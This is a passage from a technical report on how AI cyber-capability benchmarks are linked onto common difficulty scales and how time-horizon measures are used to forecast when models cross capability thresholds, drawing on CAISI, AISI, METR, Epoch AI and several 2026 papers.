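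Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used shared models to link thousands of questions. Their system, ATLAS, chooses each question to suit its current estimate of a model's ability. Different models therefore answer different questions, and their scores are comparable only if all the questions lie on one scale. Fitting all the questions together would have taken too much computing, so the researchers split each of five benchmarks into 6 to 50 groups of questions and fitted each group separately. They then aligned the groups by the mean-sigma method, using the thousands of models that had answered every question. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, ATLAS could then estimate a model's ability from about 41 of the 5,600 questions, with an average error of 0.157 on a scale where abilities run from roughly −3 to 3. Hacking evaluations involve a few dozen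 models at most, so their links will be far less exact.

### Rerunning stored models

AI models make better anchors than pupils in one respect. A pupil who sits two tests may tire or improve with practice, so schools sometimes have half the pupils take the tests in the opposite order to balance this out. An evaluator can restart a stored model in its original state, even if the second test appears two years after the first.

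*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses this property to link benchmarks that changed repeatedly between 2024 and 2026. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, has results on 17 of the 40 tests in the analysis, spanning all three years. The link assumes that a stored version's capability stays the same, so the paper counts a model name as a separate version if the developer has pointed it to updated weights. The paper also treats a benchmark as a new test if more than half of the models change score between two records of it, with a median change of at least one percentage point.

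The advantage ends when a developer retires a closed model, because outside evaluators can no longer run it. A new suite may appear a month after the retirement of the last model that could have linked it to the old one. Evaluators can guard against this by running every available model, including outdated ones, on a new suite as soon as they have it. Open-weight models carry less risk, since anyone can keep a copy.

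Schools with thousands of pupils can link two tests by giving each test to a random half of the pupils and assuming that the halves are equally able. AI evaluators lack this option because two random halves of thirty AI models could easily differ in ability by more than the difference in test difficulty that the evaluator wants to measure.

### Fitting everything at once, or holding old difficulties fixed

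Evaluators can skip the conversion step by putting the results from all suites in one table, leaving a cell blank where a model did not attempt a task, and fitting the whole table at once. Each shared model then has one ability and each shared task has one difficulty, which puts all the suites on the same scale. Psychometricians call this concurrent calibration.

A combined fit uses every result, but it can hide a missing link. If two suites share no models or tasks, software that uses a prior will still return a distance between them, but that distance will come from the prior. Evaluators should therefore check that shared models or tasks connect every suite to the rest before they trust the fit.

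Another drawback is that each new suite changes the old estimates. Suppose a developer's policy sets a threshold at 1,500 points in March, and refitting in June moves the whole scale. The developer must then work out whether a higher score reflects a more capable model or the change in scale.

Fixed-parameter calibration avoids this. The evaluator keeps the old tasks' difficulties fixed and runs a set of reference models on both the new tasks and the old tasks that serve as anchors. Results on the anchors place the models on the old scale, and results on the new tasks then place those tasks on it.

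Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains*, tested this approach on results from about 400 language models, adding datasets one at a time. With 100 anchor questions per dataset, they predicted a model's score on the full dataset to within two or three percentage points. Refitting everything was no more accurate and took more computation with each addition. Choosing anchors from across the range of difficulty and discrimination gave much smaller errors than choosing those with the highest discrimination. On one of the two collections of datasets, predictions were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable only with about 100.

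Holding anchors fixed also preserves their faults. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a scale for 782 models by fitting ten anchor benchmarks first and then fitting the others against them. This kept new benchmarks with few results from distorting the link between older and newer models. But six of the anchors showed signs that test material had leaked into training data. When Zhu removed those six, the models' ranking barely changed (the correlation with the old ranking was 0.998), but the distances between models did change. Zhu was using the scale to estimate how fast AI prices fall for a given level of capability, and under one treatment of measurement error, the estimate dropped from about 53% a year to about 30%.

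A forecast of when AI will cross a threshold also depends on distances on the scale, so two scales can agree on which model is best and still give different dates. A sensible compromise is to publish results on a scale with fixed anchors and occasionally refit everything as a check.

### Where a link carries information

A shared model does little to link two suites if it solves every task in one or no task in the other. The table below shows how quickly the information from a shared model shrinks as the gap in difficulty between the suites grows. It assumes fifty equally hard tasks in each suite, a discrimination of 1 for every task, and one shared model whose ability lies halfway between the two suites' difficulties.

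| Gap in difficulty between the suites | The model's two scores | Standard error of the link |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% and 50% | 69 points |
| 2 logits (347 points) | 73% and 27% | 78 points |
| 4 logits (695 points) | 88% and 12% | 107 points |
| 8 logits (1,390 points) | 98% and 2% | 261 points |

Three such models would reduce the error across a four-logit gap from 107 to 62 points. Across an eight-logit gap, an evaluator would need about eighteen to get a similar error. Real suites contain tasks of varied difficulty, which makes them easier to link across wide gaps. But models may be relatively better at one suite's kind of task than the other's, which adds error that only more shared models can reduce.

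Shared tasks have the same limitation. If every model in the newer group solves a task, we learn only that the task is easy for them. Li and colleagues drop questions that more than 95% of models answer correctly. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps a task as an anchor only if at least one reference model solves it between 20% and 80% of the time. At 20% or 80%, an attempt still gives 64% of the maximum possible information.

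These rules create a problem for cyber evaluators. The only tasks with a long record are the easy ones in use since 2023, and current models solve nearly all of them. The best anchors for the next suite are the hardest tasks that today's models sometimes solve, so evaluators have to choose them before models solve them reliably.

### How errors add along a chain

A record that covers several years usually needs a chain of links, because no model is informative on both the oldest and the newest suite. If the errors in the links are independent, their squares add. Three links with a standard error of 60 points each give

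√(60² + 60² + 60²) ≈ 104 points

The 95% margin of error is then about ±204 points. At a gain of 300 points a year, that makes the forecast date uncertain by about eight months in either direction, before counting any uncertainty about the trend.

When two suites are far apart in difficulty, linking them through an intermediate suite can be more accurate than linking them directly. If the suites are eight logits apart, two shared models midway between them give a direct link with a standard error of 185 points. If the evaluator has a fifty-task suite of intermediate difficulty, the same number of test runs can make two links of four logits each, with one shared model per link, and the combined error falls to 152 points. Dividing the gap into four links of two logits each takes twice as many runs and doesn't reduce the error further, since it gives 156 points.

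Errors with a common cause grow faster over several links than independent errors do. If leaked solutions make the anchors look 60 points too easy in every link, the total error after three links is 180 points. Errors in the scale's units multiply, so if each of three links stretches the scale by 10% and nobody notices, distances end up 33% too large. Fitting all the results at once does not remove the need for links. If only a few models from 2025 connect the 2024 and 2026 suites, the distance between the suites still depends on those models.

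Habba and colleagues found that their prediction error stayed low as they added datasets, but this doesn't show that errors stop accumulating as the tests get harder. They measured how well they could predict scores on each new dataset, not how far the scale had drifted since the start. They also added the datasets in random order, whereas each new cyber suite tends to be harder than the last. Their result does support fixed anchors as an efficient way to predict scores.

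### Linking whole benchmarks

Many developers publish only a model's overall score on a benchmark, without saying which tasks it solved. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, showed how to link benchmarks from these scores alone. Their model gives each AI model one capability, C, and gives each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

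The formula has the same shape as the two-parameter model, with a whole benchmark in place of a single task. The slope reflects how much the tasks vary in difficulty. Scores rise steeply with capability when the tasks are about equally hard, and slowly when some are easy and others very hard.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together, so the researchers left out any model with three or fewer scores. They set the scale's zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. On harder benchmarks with steeper slopes, the same difference in capability produces a much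 larger difference in score.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method. Epoch AI updates the index as new results appear, and it covered 41 benchmarks by mid-2026. CAISI's scale of 16 benchmarks, including its cyber tests, likewise depends on models tested on several of them. Ho and colleagues also use their scale to forecast AI capabilities.

Working with whole benchmarks takes little effort because the method can use scores that others have already published. But the fit doesn't estimate the difficulty of individual tasks, so it cannot place a task that represents a cyber threshold on the scale. The fit also depends on how publishers group tasks into benchmarks, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding any results. Many of the published scores were also produced with different scaffolds, so some apparent differences between models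 are due to the software around them.

A single capability number also doesn't capture a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on one that uses images. A general index could therefore misjudge a model that is unusually good at hacking.

Difficulty estimates are least certain for the hardest benchmarks. Few models score well on them, so most results lie on the flat lower part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates these benchmarks' difficulty. For a safety forecast, overestimating difficulty is more dangerous than underestimating it, because it makes a threshold look further away than it is.

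### How many shared models a link needs

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined how well the public record supports such links. One test used results from METR, a research organisation that measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR has revised its task suite, and seven models in Costa's audit have results on both versions.

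Costa plotted the logarithm of each model's new horizon against the logarithm of its old one. A slope of 1 would mean the revision had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, shifting them all equally on a logarithmic scale. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out one model at a time gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275. At a slope of 1.206, two models whose horizons differ by a factor of 16 on the old suite differ by a factor of about 28 on the new one. If horizons doubled every seven months on the old suite, they would double about every 5.8 months on the new one.

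Whether a link has a stretch can also depend on the units of the scores. Costa compared six models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.976 in logits, 1.312 in raw percentages and 1.984 in the logarithms of the percentages. Logits are the natural choice for item response theory, and in logits the link looks like a pure shift. But with only six models, the 95% interval for that slope runs from 0.793 to 1.159, so the link could still include a substantial stretch or compression.

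Costa estimates that, with so few shared models, a distortion had to be about 25% for each comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 shared models for the METR suites and 23 for the MMLU pair, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same.

Costa's paper is a single-author preprint, and its regression is a diagnostic rather than a full linking model. The regression treats the old scores as exact, but random error in them would tend to pull the slope towards zero, so the true stretch could be larger than 1.206. The lower end of the interval, however, allows for almost no stretch. The METR result is a good reason to check for a stretch whenever a suite changes, but it can't reliably predict how large the next one will be.

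Few pairs of cyber suites share 23 models, let alone 31. Evaluators need fewer shared models if they choose ones that differ widely in ability, because doubling the spread of the models' scores improves the slope estimate as much as quadrupling the number of models. The spread is limited because each model must still solve some tasks and fail others in both suites.

Costa also recommends rerunning a standing panel of open-weight models, which no developer can withdraw. This work has hardly begun, since the audit found no METR horizon for any of its 35 open-weight models. Such a panel would make the lower and middle parts of a cyber scale more stable. But open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months, so the hardest tasks would still need closed models as anchors. A forecaster without enough shared models to estimate the slope can at least convert the threshold twice, with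 slopes of 1 and 1.2, and report both dates.

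## Difficulty scales already fitted to cyber tasks

In May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) scored GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on general ability, with cyber as one of five equally weighted domains. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported cyber results on a separate scale.

### How CAISI built its cyber scale

CAISI again used the one-parameter model. Four tests feed the cyber fit.

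| Test | Tasks in the full test | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | Solve CTF tasks from professional competitions |
| CVE-Bench | 40 | Exploit known flaws in web applications |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 285 | Solve difficult CTF tasks from an Arizona State University platform |
| ExploitBench | 41 | Build the most powerful exploit it can from a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine |

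CAISI now treats Cybench and CVE-Bench as historical and reports new models' scores only on the other two benchmarks. Keeping the older pair in the fit extends the scale back to models that were never run on the newer benchmarks. The strongest models help little in linking the older and newer benchmarks, since Mythos Preview essentially saturates Cybench, according to Epoch AI.

On the CTF-Archive-Diamond tasks, every model uses the same scaffold, a standard agent loop called ReAct, with a budget of one million weighted tokens. Each token the model writes counts as 1. Each distinct input token counts as 0.23, and every input token processed, including repeats, counts as a further 0.02. Repeats add up because an agent usually rereads its history at each step. For example, a run might write 400,000 tokens and read 600,000 distinct input tokens, but process 20 million input tokens in total.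 Its weighted total would be 400,000 + 138,000 + 400,000 = 938,000, just within the budget.

On ExploitBench, models instead get 300 messages per task and a scaffold tuned to match the benchmark's public version. The rules are the same for every model, so comparing models on ExploitBench is fair, but the fitted difficulty gap between an ExploitBench task and a CTF task depends partly on how the allowances for the two differ. CAISI also tested the leading closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so that blocked requests would not look like a lack of skill.

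### Placing DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In CAISI's May evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, compared with 46% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI estimated the 32% from a subset of the tasks.

This can be better than taking the plain percentage. Suppose an AI model attempts 95 equally hard tasks from a 285-task test and solves 48, or 51%. Other models' results have shown that the remaining 190 tasks are 1.5 logits harder. Under the one-parameter model, the AI model has a 19% chance of solving each of them, so it would be expected to solve about 35 more. Its estimated score on the full test is therefore 29%.

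The filled-in score is less certain than a measured one. In CAISI's July table, every other model's CTF score has a standard error of just under three points, which is what one attempt at each of 285 tasks would give. The table gives no standard error for DeepSeek V4 Pro's 32%. A plain percentage from a random 95 tasks would have a standard error of almost five points. CAISI has not said how many tasks the subset contained, or whether the prediction came from a general fit or a cyber one. A prediction from a general fit would rest on the assumption that DeepSeek V4 Pro is as good at hacking as its results in mathematics and science suggest. Because the 32% is partly a prediction from the scale, it cannot count as evidence that the scale is right.

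Fitting cyber tasks separately can change which earlier model a new one appears to match. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, in June 2026. CAISI judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The cyber match is loose, though. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and Opus 4.6 scored 46%. Chance could explain the difference, but if it is real, it amounts to about 50 points on the scale.

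The placement of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is the least certain of the three. Because of the way the model was hosted, CAISI and the UK's AISI ran only a few tests on it in July, and NIST reports that its position on the cyber scale comes from ExploitBench alone. Its confidence interval is therefore wider than the other models'. Using the information formula as a rough guide, if a model solves 41 pass/fail tasks 32% of the time, the estimate of its ability has a 95% margin of error of about ±114 points. Adding 285 tasks that it solves 40% of the time would reduce that to about ±39.

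Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because it doesn't allow for a model that is unusually good or bad at exploit development. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 are less than three points apart on ExploitBench (40.7% and 38.1%) but 22 points apart on CTF-Archive-Diamond (70.5% and 48.4%). If CAISI had used ExploitBench alone to place them on the scale, they would have come out nearly equal. Kimi K3 also got further than GLM-5.2 on AISI's cyber range, which supports their order on the scale but not the distance between them.

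Partial credit is another difficulty. ExploitBench awards up to sixteen results per task, while the one-parameter model allows only a pass or a fail, and CAISI doesn't explain how it reconciles them. The standard errors it published for ExploitBench scores, 0.9 to 1.1 points, match what 1,968 independent results would give (41 tasks times sixteen results times three attempts), which suggests that CAISI treated every result as independent. But the results within a task are far from independent, since an AI model that reaches the highest one gets credit for all sixteen. If all the results on a task were perfectly correlated across the three attempts, the true standard errors would be about seven times as large as the published ones. The actual figure is somewhere in between. If the scale counts results in the same way, Kimi K3's interval is too narrow for this reason as well.

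GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score rose from 21.4% to 24% between the two assessments, and neither document explains why. Kimi K3 scored 32%, so the change cuts its lead over GLM-5.2 by about a quarter.

### What CAISI has not published

CAISI has not released the checks behind its claim that the one-parameter model predicts well. Such checks should examine patterns like the contrast between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. CAISI also hasn't said how many models link the old tests to the new ones, or whether the error bars on its chart include the uncertainty of those links. In May it promised a fuller account of the method "in the near future". The July report's appendix on the method is one page long, and nothing longer seems to have appeared by December 2026. The Kimi K3 assessment, last updated in August, appears to be the latest use of the cyber scale.

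CAISI has not published the task difficulties that any such fit produces, which is the most serious gap for forecasting. Outsiders can see the models' positions and CAISI's trend line through the best of them, but not how far above GPT-5.5 the hardest ExploitBench tasks lie, so they can't mark a threshold on the chart. Keller and colleagues, in work that CAISI helped produce, list difficulty estimates among the benefits of this kind of modelling.

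### How far open-weight models trail

AISI reached much the same conclusion about GLM-5.2 without fitting a scale. It compared average success rates on its 70 self-contained tasks, with five attempts at each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. In all four tiers, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which are both four months older. It still matched those two models when AISI used the full 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens.

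On AISI's main cyber range, however, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The published gap of "4 to 7 months" therefore combines results from two kinds of test and is not a margin of error. AISI gives the range result less weight because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls there lacks the hacking skill for the next step or can't sustain a long plan.

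The two institutes' agreement on Opus 4.6 is good evidence for GLM-5.2's position, since they used different tasks, budgets and statistics. It is much weaker evidence that the distances on CAISI's scale are right, which a forecast also requires. An evaluator can find the closest older model as long as the models near that point are in the right order, even if the scale is badly stretched.

A third estimate comes from a cyber version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, described in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. The method adds 34 cyber benchmarks to the general index's data and fits everything together. It then holds the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates each AI model's capability from its cyber scores alone. Like the general index, it estimates difficulty only for whole benchmarks, not for individual tasks. But Epoch AI entered AISI's four tiers as separate benchmarks,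 so the fit estimates how far apart the tiers are in difficulty. Epoch AI also corrected for tests with a ceiling below 100%, treating 65% as a perfect score on ExploitGym.

The best open-weight model on this index was the later GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, a gap that Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October. This is wider than the four-month gap on AISI's self-contained tasks, but the two figures don't conflict, because AISI had warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

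Epoch AI publishes the processed scores behind its cyber index, so other researchers can refit it. The index can show a sudden jump or a gap between models, but not the long-run pace of cyber progress, because Epoch AI rescales it to rise as fast as the general index.

### CWE-bench and the positions of individual tasks

Two recent papers estimate a difficulty for each task, though both use defensive tasks. In *CWE-bench*, an agent receives a software repository with planted flaws and a description of the threats the software faces, but no hint of what is wrong or where. The agent's patch passes only if it blocks the exploits and the software still works. The best agent, which runs Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 67% of its attempts.

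Every agent attempted every task four times, so the scale ranks them in the same order as their success rates. Beyond that ranking, the scale shows how difficult the tasks are relative to the agents' abilities. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success is 77% for the four strongest agents, 61% for the middle two and 42% for the other five. In chess-style rating points, each group is a little over 130 points above the next.

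Of the 66 tasks whose difficulty is above the strongest agent's ability, 20 had no success in 44 attempts, so their exact positions are unknown. The other 46 have at least one success, so they are better anchors for the next generation of agents.

The results also contain a pattern that the one-parameter model cannot reproduce. Claude Opus 5.5 passed some attempts and failed others on 66 tasks, while GPT-6 Astra did so on only 44. The model predicts roughly equal numbers, because the two agents have similar success rates (67% and 64%). GPT-6 Astra tends to solve a task every time or never. Giving each task its own discrimination parameter would not fix the mismatch, because the difference is between the agents. A forecaster who relied on the fitted curve would probably overestimate how much GPT-6 Astra gains from extra attempts.

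An agent's position on this scale depends on its scaffold as well as its model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra ran in their developers' own scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex respectively. Attempts blocked by the provider's safety filter also counted as failures, whereas CAISI tested with such filters switched off.

### SecProbe and adaptive choice of tasks

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a fitted scale in *SecProbe* to choose which tasks to run next. They tested eighteen agents (nine models, each in two scaffolds) on repairing flaws in small software projects that language models had written.

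1. All the agents attempt a first batch of 150 tasks.
2. A two-parameter model estimates the agents' abilities and each task's difficulty and discrimination.
3. The system looks for an ability level where there are many agents but the tasks provide little information.
4. It picks existing tasks suited to that level or, if there are none, has language models write new ones.
5. The agents attempt the new batch, and the cycle repeats until no large gap in information remains.

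This procedure reached a set target for information after 244 tasks, 26% fewer than the 328 needed when new tasks were written at random and 30% fewer than the 346 needed when they were written all at once. Luo and colleagues also kept three of the models out of building and calibrating the tasks. To estimate those models' abilities to within their chosen error, they needed 140 tasks when they picked the most informative task each time and 181 when they picked at random. They measured the error against the estimate from all 353 tasks in the final pool, so this shows how quickly a shorter test agrees with the full pool, but not whether the full pool's estimates are correct.

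The system can also aim for a given difficulty when it writes a task. For each of thirty combinations of flaw and program, it wrote an easy, a medium and a hard version. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 44% of the easy versions, 27% of the medium and 13% of the hard, and the three versions came out in the intended order in 22 of the thirty sets. That is accurate enough to fill gaps in a scale if evaluators measure each new task's difficulty afterwards.

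Luo and colleagues refitted the results with two other response models to see how much the choice of model matters. The one-parameter model's ranking of agents had a correlation of 0.96 with the original. If the rankings cover all eighteen agents, this means that an agent typically moves by one or two places. A more elaborate model, which lets an agent's ability vary by programming language and kind of flaw, gave a correlation of 0.98. The choice of tasks was also fairly stable: of the next 20 tasks, 16 stayed the same under the one-parameter model and 18 under the elaborate one. The comparison does not cover how far apart the agents are in ability.

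The adaptive rule would need a change before forecasters could use it. It searches for gaps at the ability levels of today's agents, so it seldom targets tasks well above the best agent's level, where threshold-level tasks lie. An evaluator could instead have it target the abilities expected of models a year from now.

### Linking these scales to one another

These scales have few models in common, and the results for those models do not suggest a simple conversion between the scales. CAISI and SecProbe both tested Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In CAISI's results on CTF-Archive-Diamond, Opus 4.8 scored 48% and DeepSeek V4 Pro an estimated 32%. In SecProbe, DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked third of nine models, above Opus 4.8. A conversion based on these two models would have a negative slope, so higher ability on one scale would convert to lower ability on the other.

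Results differ even between the two repair tests. GLM-5.3, the only model in both, had the highest success rate of the nine models in SecProbe and the lowest of the eleven in *CWE-bench*. The other models and the scaffolds were different, which may explain much of the contrast. To find out, evaluators would have to run the same agents in the same scaffolds on both sets of tasks.

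## Using human working time as the difficulty scale

The scales described so far are built entirely from AI models' results, so two scales with few models in common are hard to combine. But people can attempt the tasks in both tests. If evaluators know how long a skilled person needs for each task, they can use that time as the measure of difficulty.

METR developed this approach, mainly for software tasks. It usually reports time horizons at a 50% or 80% success rate. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

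### How to calculate a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long. METR runs each model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, it then fits a logistic curve that predicts each model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.

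If t is a task's human time and h is the model's 50% horizon, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

This is the item response formula with log₂ h as the ability and log₂ t as the difficulty. The slope, β, is how much a model's log-odds of success increase when the task gets half as long.

Suppose Model J has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and a slope of 0.6. Its chance of success is 65% on a 32-minute task, 77% on a 16-minute task and 86% on an 8-minute task. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, or 1.39 logits, and dividing 1.39 by the slope gives 2.31 halvings of task time. The 80% horizon is therefore 64/2^2.31, or about 13 minutes.

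Human times set each task's difficulty in advance, so evaluators can fit each AI model's curve separately and calculate a horizon for a single model. Item response theory needs results from many models to estimate the difficulties. The human-time method also fits a slope for each AI model, whereas the two-parameter item response model fits one, called the discrimination, for each task.

When models have different slopes, their ranking can depend on the chosen success rate. If Model K has a 50% horizon of 40 minutes and a slope of 1.2, its 80% horizon is 18 minutes, so it trails Model J at 50% but leads at 80%. The 80% horizon is more relevant to capability thresholds, because the evidence that a model has crossed one is that it reliably solves tasks at that level. Some thresholds might require an even higher success rate, but Model J's 99% horizon is only 19 seconds. METR does not report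 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Time horizons for hacking

In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), Peters, a software engineer who paid for the project personally, applied METR's method to 552 tasks from five benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks consist of short terminal commands and the other three of CTF tasks.

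| Benchmark | Tasks | Human time | Source of the times |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 200 | 1–30 seconds | Estimates, based on a subset done by hand |
| NL2Bash | 162 | 4 seconds – 4 minutes | Estimates made with AI help |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | 10 seconds – 10 minutes | Estimates made with AI help |
| NYU CTF | 50 | 2 minutes – 6 hours | Estimates made with AI help |
| Cybench | 40 | 2 minutes – 25 hours | First team to solve the task in competition |

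Peters fitted a trend to seven leading models released between 2019 and mid-2025. Their 50% horizons doubled about every five months, and the best models reached six minutes. METR had found a horizon of about an hour for software tasks.

These figures rest on limited data. Only Cybench, which supplies 7% of the tasks, has recorded human times, and 84% of all the tasks take ten minutes or less. Each model attempted each task once. OpenAI's o4-mini did slightly better than the larger o3, which Peters attributed mainly to chance.

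Later that year, *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) described a larger study, to be led by Jack Payne. It would give each model three to five attempts per task and pay a security expert to estimate how long the tasks take humans. It would also add CVE-Bench and CyberGym, which use flaws in real software, because all the longer tasks in the first study were CTF tasks.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, published a study in 2026 that used the same seven benchmarks. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 452* that Lyptus assembled 291 tasks, with time estimates calibrated by ten offensive security professionals, and tested fifteen models. Horizons doubled every 9.8 months for models released since 2019, and every 5.7 months for those since 2024. The newest leading models were above both trend lines, with 50% horizons of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex and 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6.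 These results used a budget of two million tokens per task. With ten million, GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

AISI calculates horizons from its own self-contained tasks, using measured expert times for over a third of them and expert estimates for the rest. It focuses on the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under AISI's usual cap of 2.5 million tokens. In February 2026 it estimated that the best models' horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

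The three studies roughly agree on the recent pace, with doubling times of 5, 5.7 and 4.7 months, but their horizons are not comparable. Peters's best models, from mid-2025, had horizons of six minutes, while Opus 4.6, released about eight months later, had a horizon of 3.2 hours in Lyptus's study. That would be five doublings in eight months, but at either study's own pace, the horizon would have grown only to between 16 and 18 minutes. Most of the difference must come from the choice of tasks, the human times and the limits on each attempt, such as Peters's maximum of 25 tool calls on a CTF task. Both studies tested o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so comparing those models' horizons would show how much the measurement changed.

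### When models outgrow the longest tasks

To locate a model's horizon, evaluators need tasks long enough that the model fails some of them. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview always solves all six. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token cap.

At that level, the horizon depends mostly on the slope. If a model succeeds at 95% of ten-hour tasks, its log-odds are 2.94. Its 50% horizon would then be 55 hours with a slope of 1.2, but 300 hours with a slope of 0.6. A suite without tasks longer than ten hours gives little evidence about which slope is right. AISI says that without the cap, success rates are so high that it cannot calculate a horizon. Horizons measured with the cap understate what the models can do.

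METR faces the same limit and warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has fewer very long tasks than short ones, and the human times for the long ones are more often guesses. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) again described the abilities METR tracks as "getting harder to measure".

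### Does human time match difficulty for AI?

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption behind time horizons by estimating difficulty without human times. They fitted a two-parameter statistical model to pass/fail results from METR's tasks and four other benchmarks, covering about half of all model–task pairs. They then compared the estimated difficulties of METR's 170 tasks with the logarithms of the human times.

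The relation between difficulty and log human time was close to a straight line, with difficulty accounting for 81% of the variation in log human time (R² = 0.81). Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time, so a task two units harder takes a person about five times as long.

The 170 tasks range from single-step computer operations to research projects, and this wide range raises R². If the difficulties were half as spread out and the scatter around the line stayed the same, R² would be about 0.52. The tasks near a capability threshold cover a narrower range than METR's whole suite, so human time probably separates them less well than the R² for the whole suite suggests.

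METR's collections include some cybersecurity tasks, but Liu and colleagues give no separate result for them. For their cyber test, they used the line fitted to METR's tasks to convert the estimated difficulties of Cybench tasks into human times, then compared these with the first-solve times from the competitions. The predicted time was between half and double the recorded time for 92.3% of the tasks, but R² was only 0.45, which means the typical error was still about three-quarters of what it would be if we guessed the average for every task.

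The Cybench result seems to conflict with Peters's finding that horizons are about ten times shorter for hacking than for software. If hacking tasks were ten times harder for models than software tasks that take humans equally long, the times predicted from METR's line should have been far longer than the recorded ones. But Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench tasks that no model had solved, because their difficulty estimates would be unreliable. These tasks are the most likely to be much harder for AI than one would expect from their human times, so the conflict remains unresolved.

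That omission also limits how forecasters can use the result. Liu and colleagues wanted to estimate human times without paying people to do the tasks, so they needed to predict time from difficulty. A forecaster with a threshold-level task needs to do the reverse and predict how difficult the task is for AI from the time it takes a person. The Cybench comparison could not test this on unsolved tasks, where it matters most.

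BRIDGE supports METR's trend. Liu and colleagues used the estimated difficulties to find that the 50% horizon doubled about every six months and had reached about two hours by late 2025. The 80% horizon was about 40 minutes. These figures are not fully independent of METR's, because Liu and colleagues used METR's tasks to convert difficulty to human time, but most of the results came from other benchmarks.

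### Advantages of human time

A task's difficulty on a human-time scale does not depend on which models evaluators test. If a developer associates a threshold with 20-hour tasks, adding a new model cannot change which tasks those are. With item response theory, an old task's difficulty can change when analysts add a model and refit all the parameters at once.

Human times can also place a task on the scale when every model fails it. If a person completes the task in 15 hours, it goes on the scale at 15 hours, and the person's success proves that it is solvable.

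Results expressed in human working time are also easier for people outside the field to understand. Peters argues that a policymaker can grasp what it means for a model to complete a six-minute hacking task half the time. A score of 1,260 points needs more explanation.

Human times could in principle link two suites that share no models or tasks, as long as similar people did both sets of tasks under similar conditions. But a common unit may not be enough. Both of METR's suites use human times, yet Costa's comparison suggested that the revision increased the distances between models by about a fifth.

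### Errors in the human times

The competition times in Cybench come from the fastest team rather than a typical expert. When a reader pointed this out, Peters agreed and said it could explain much of the gap between the hacking and software horizons, because the estimates for the other CTF tasks were based on Cybench times. Competition times can also be too long, because a team may work on other problems first.

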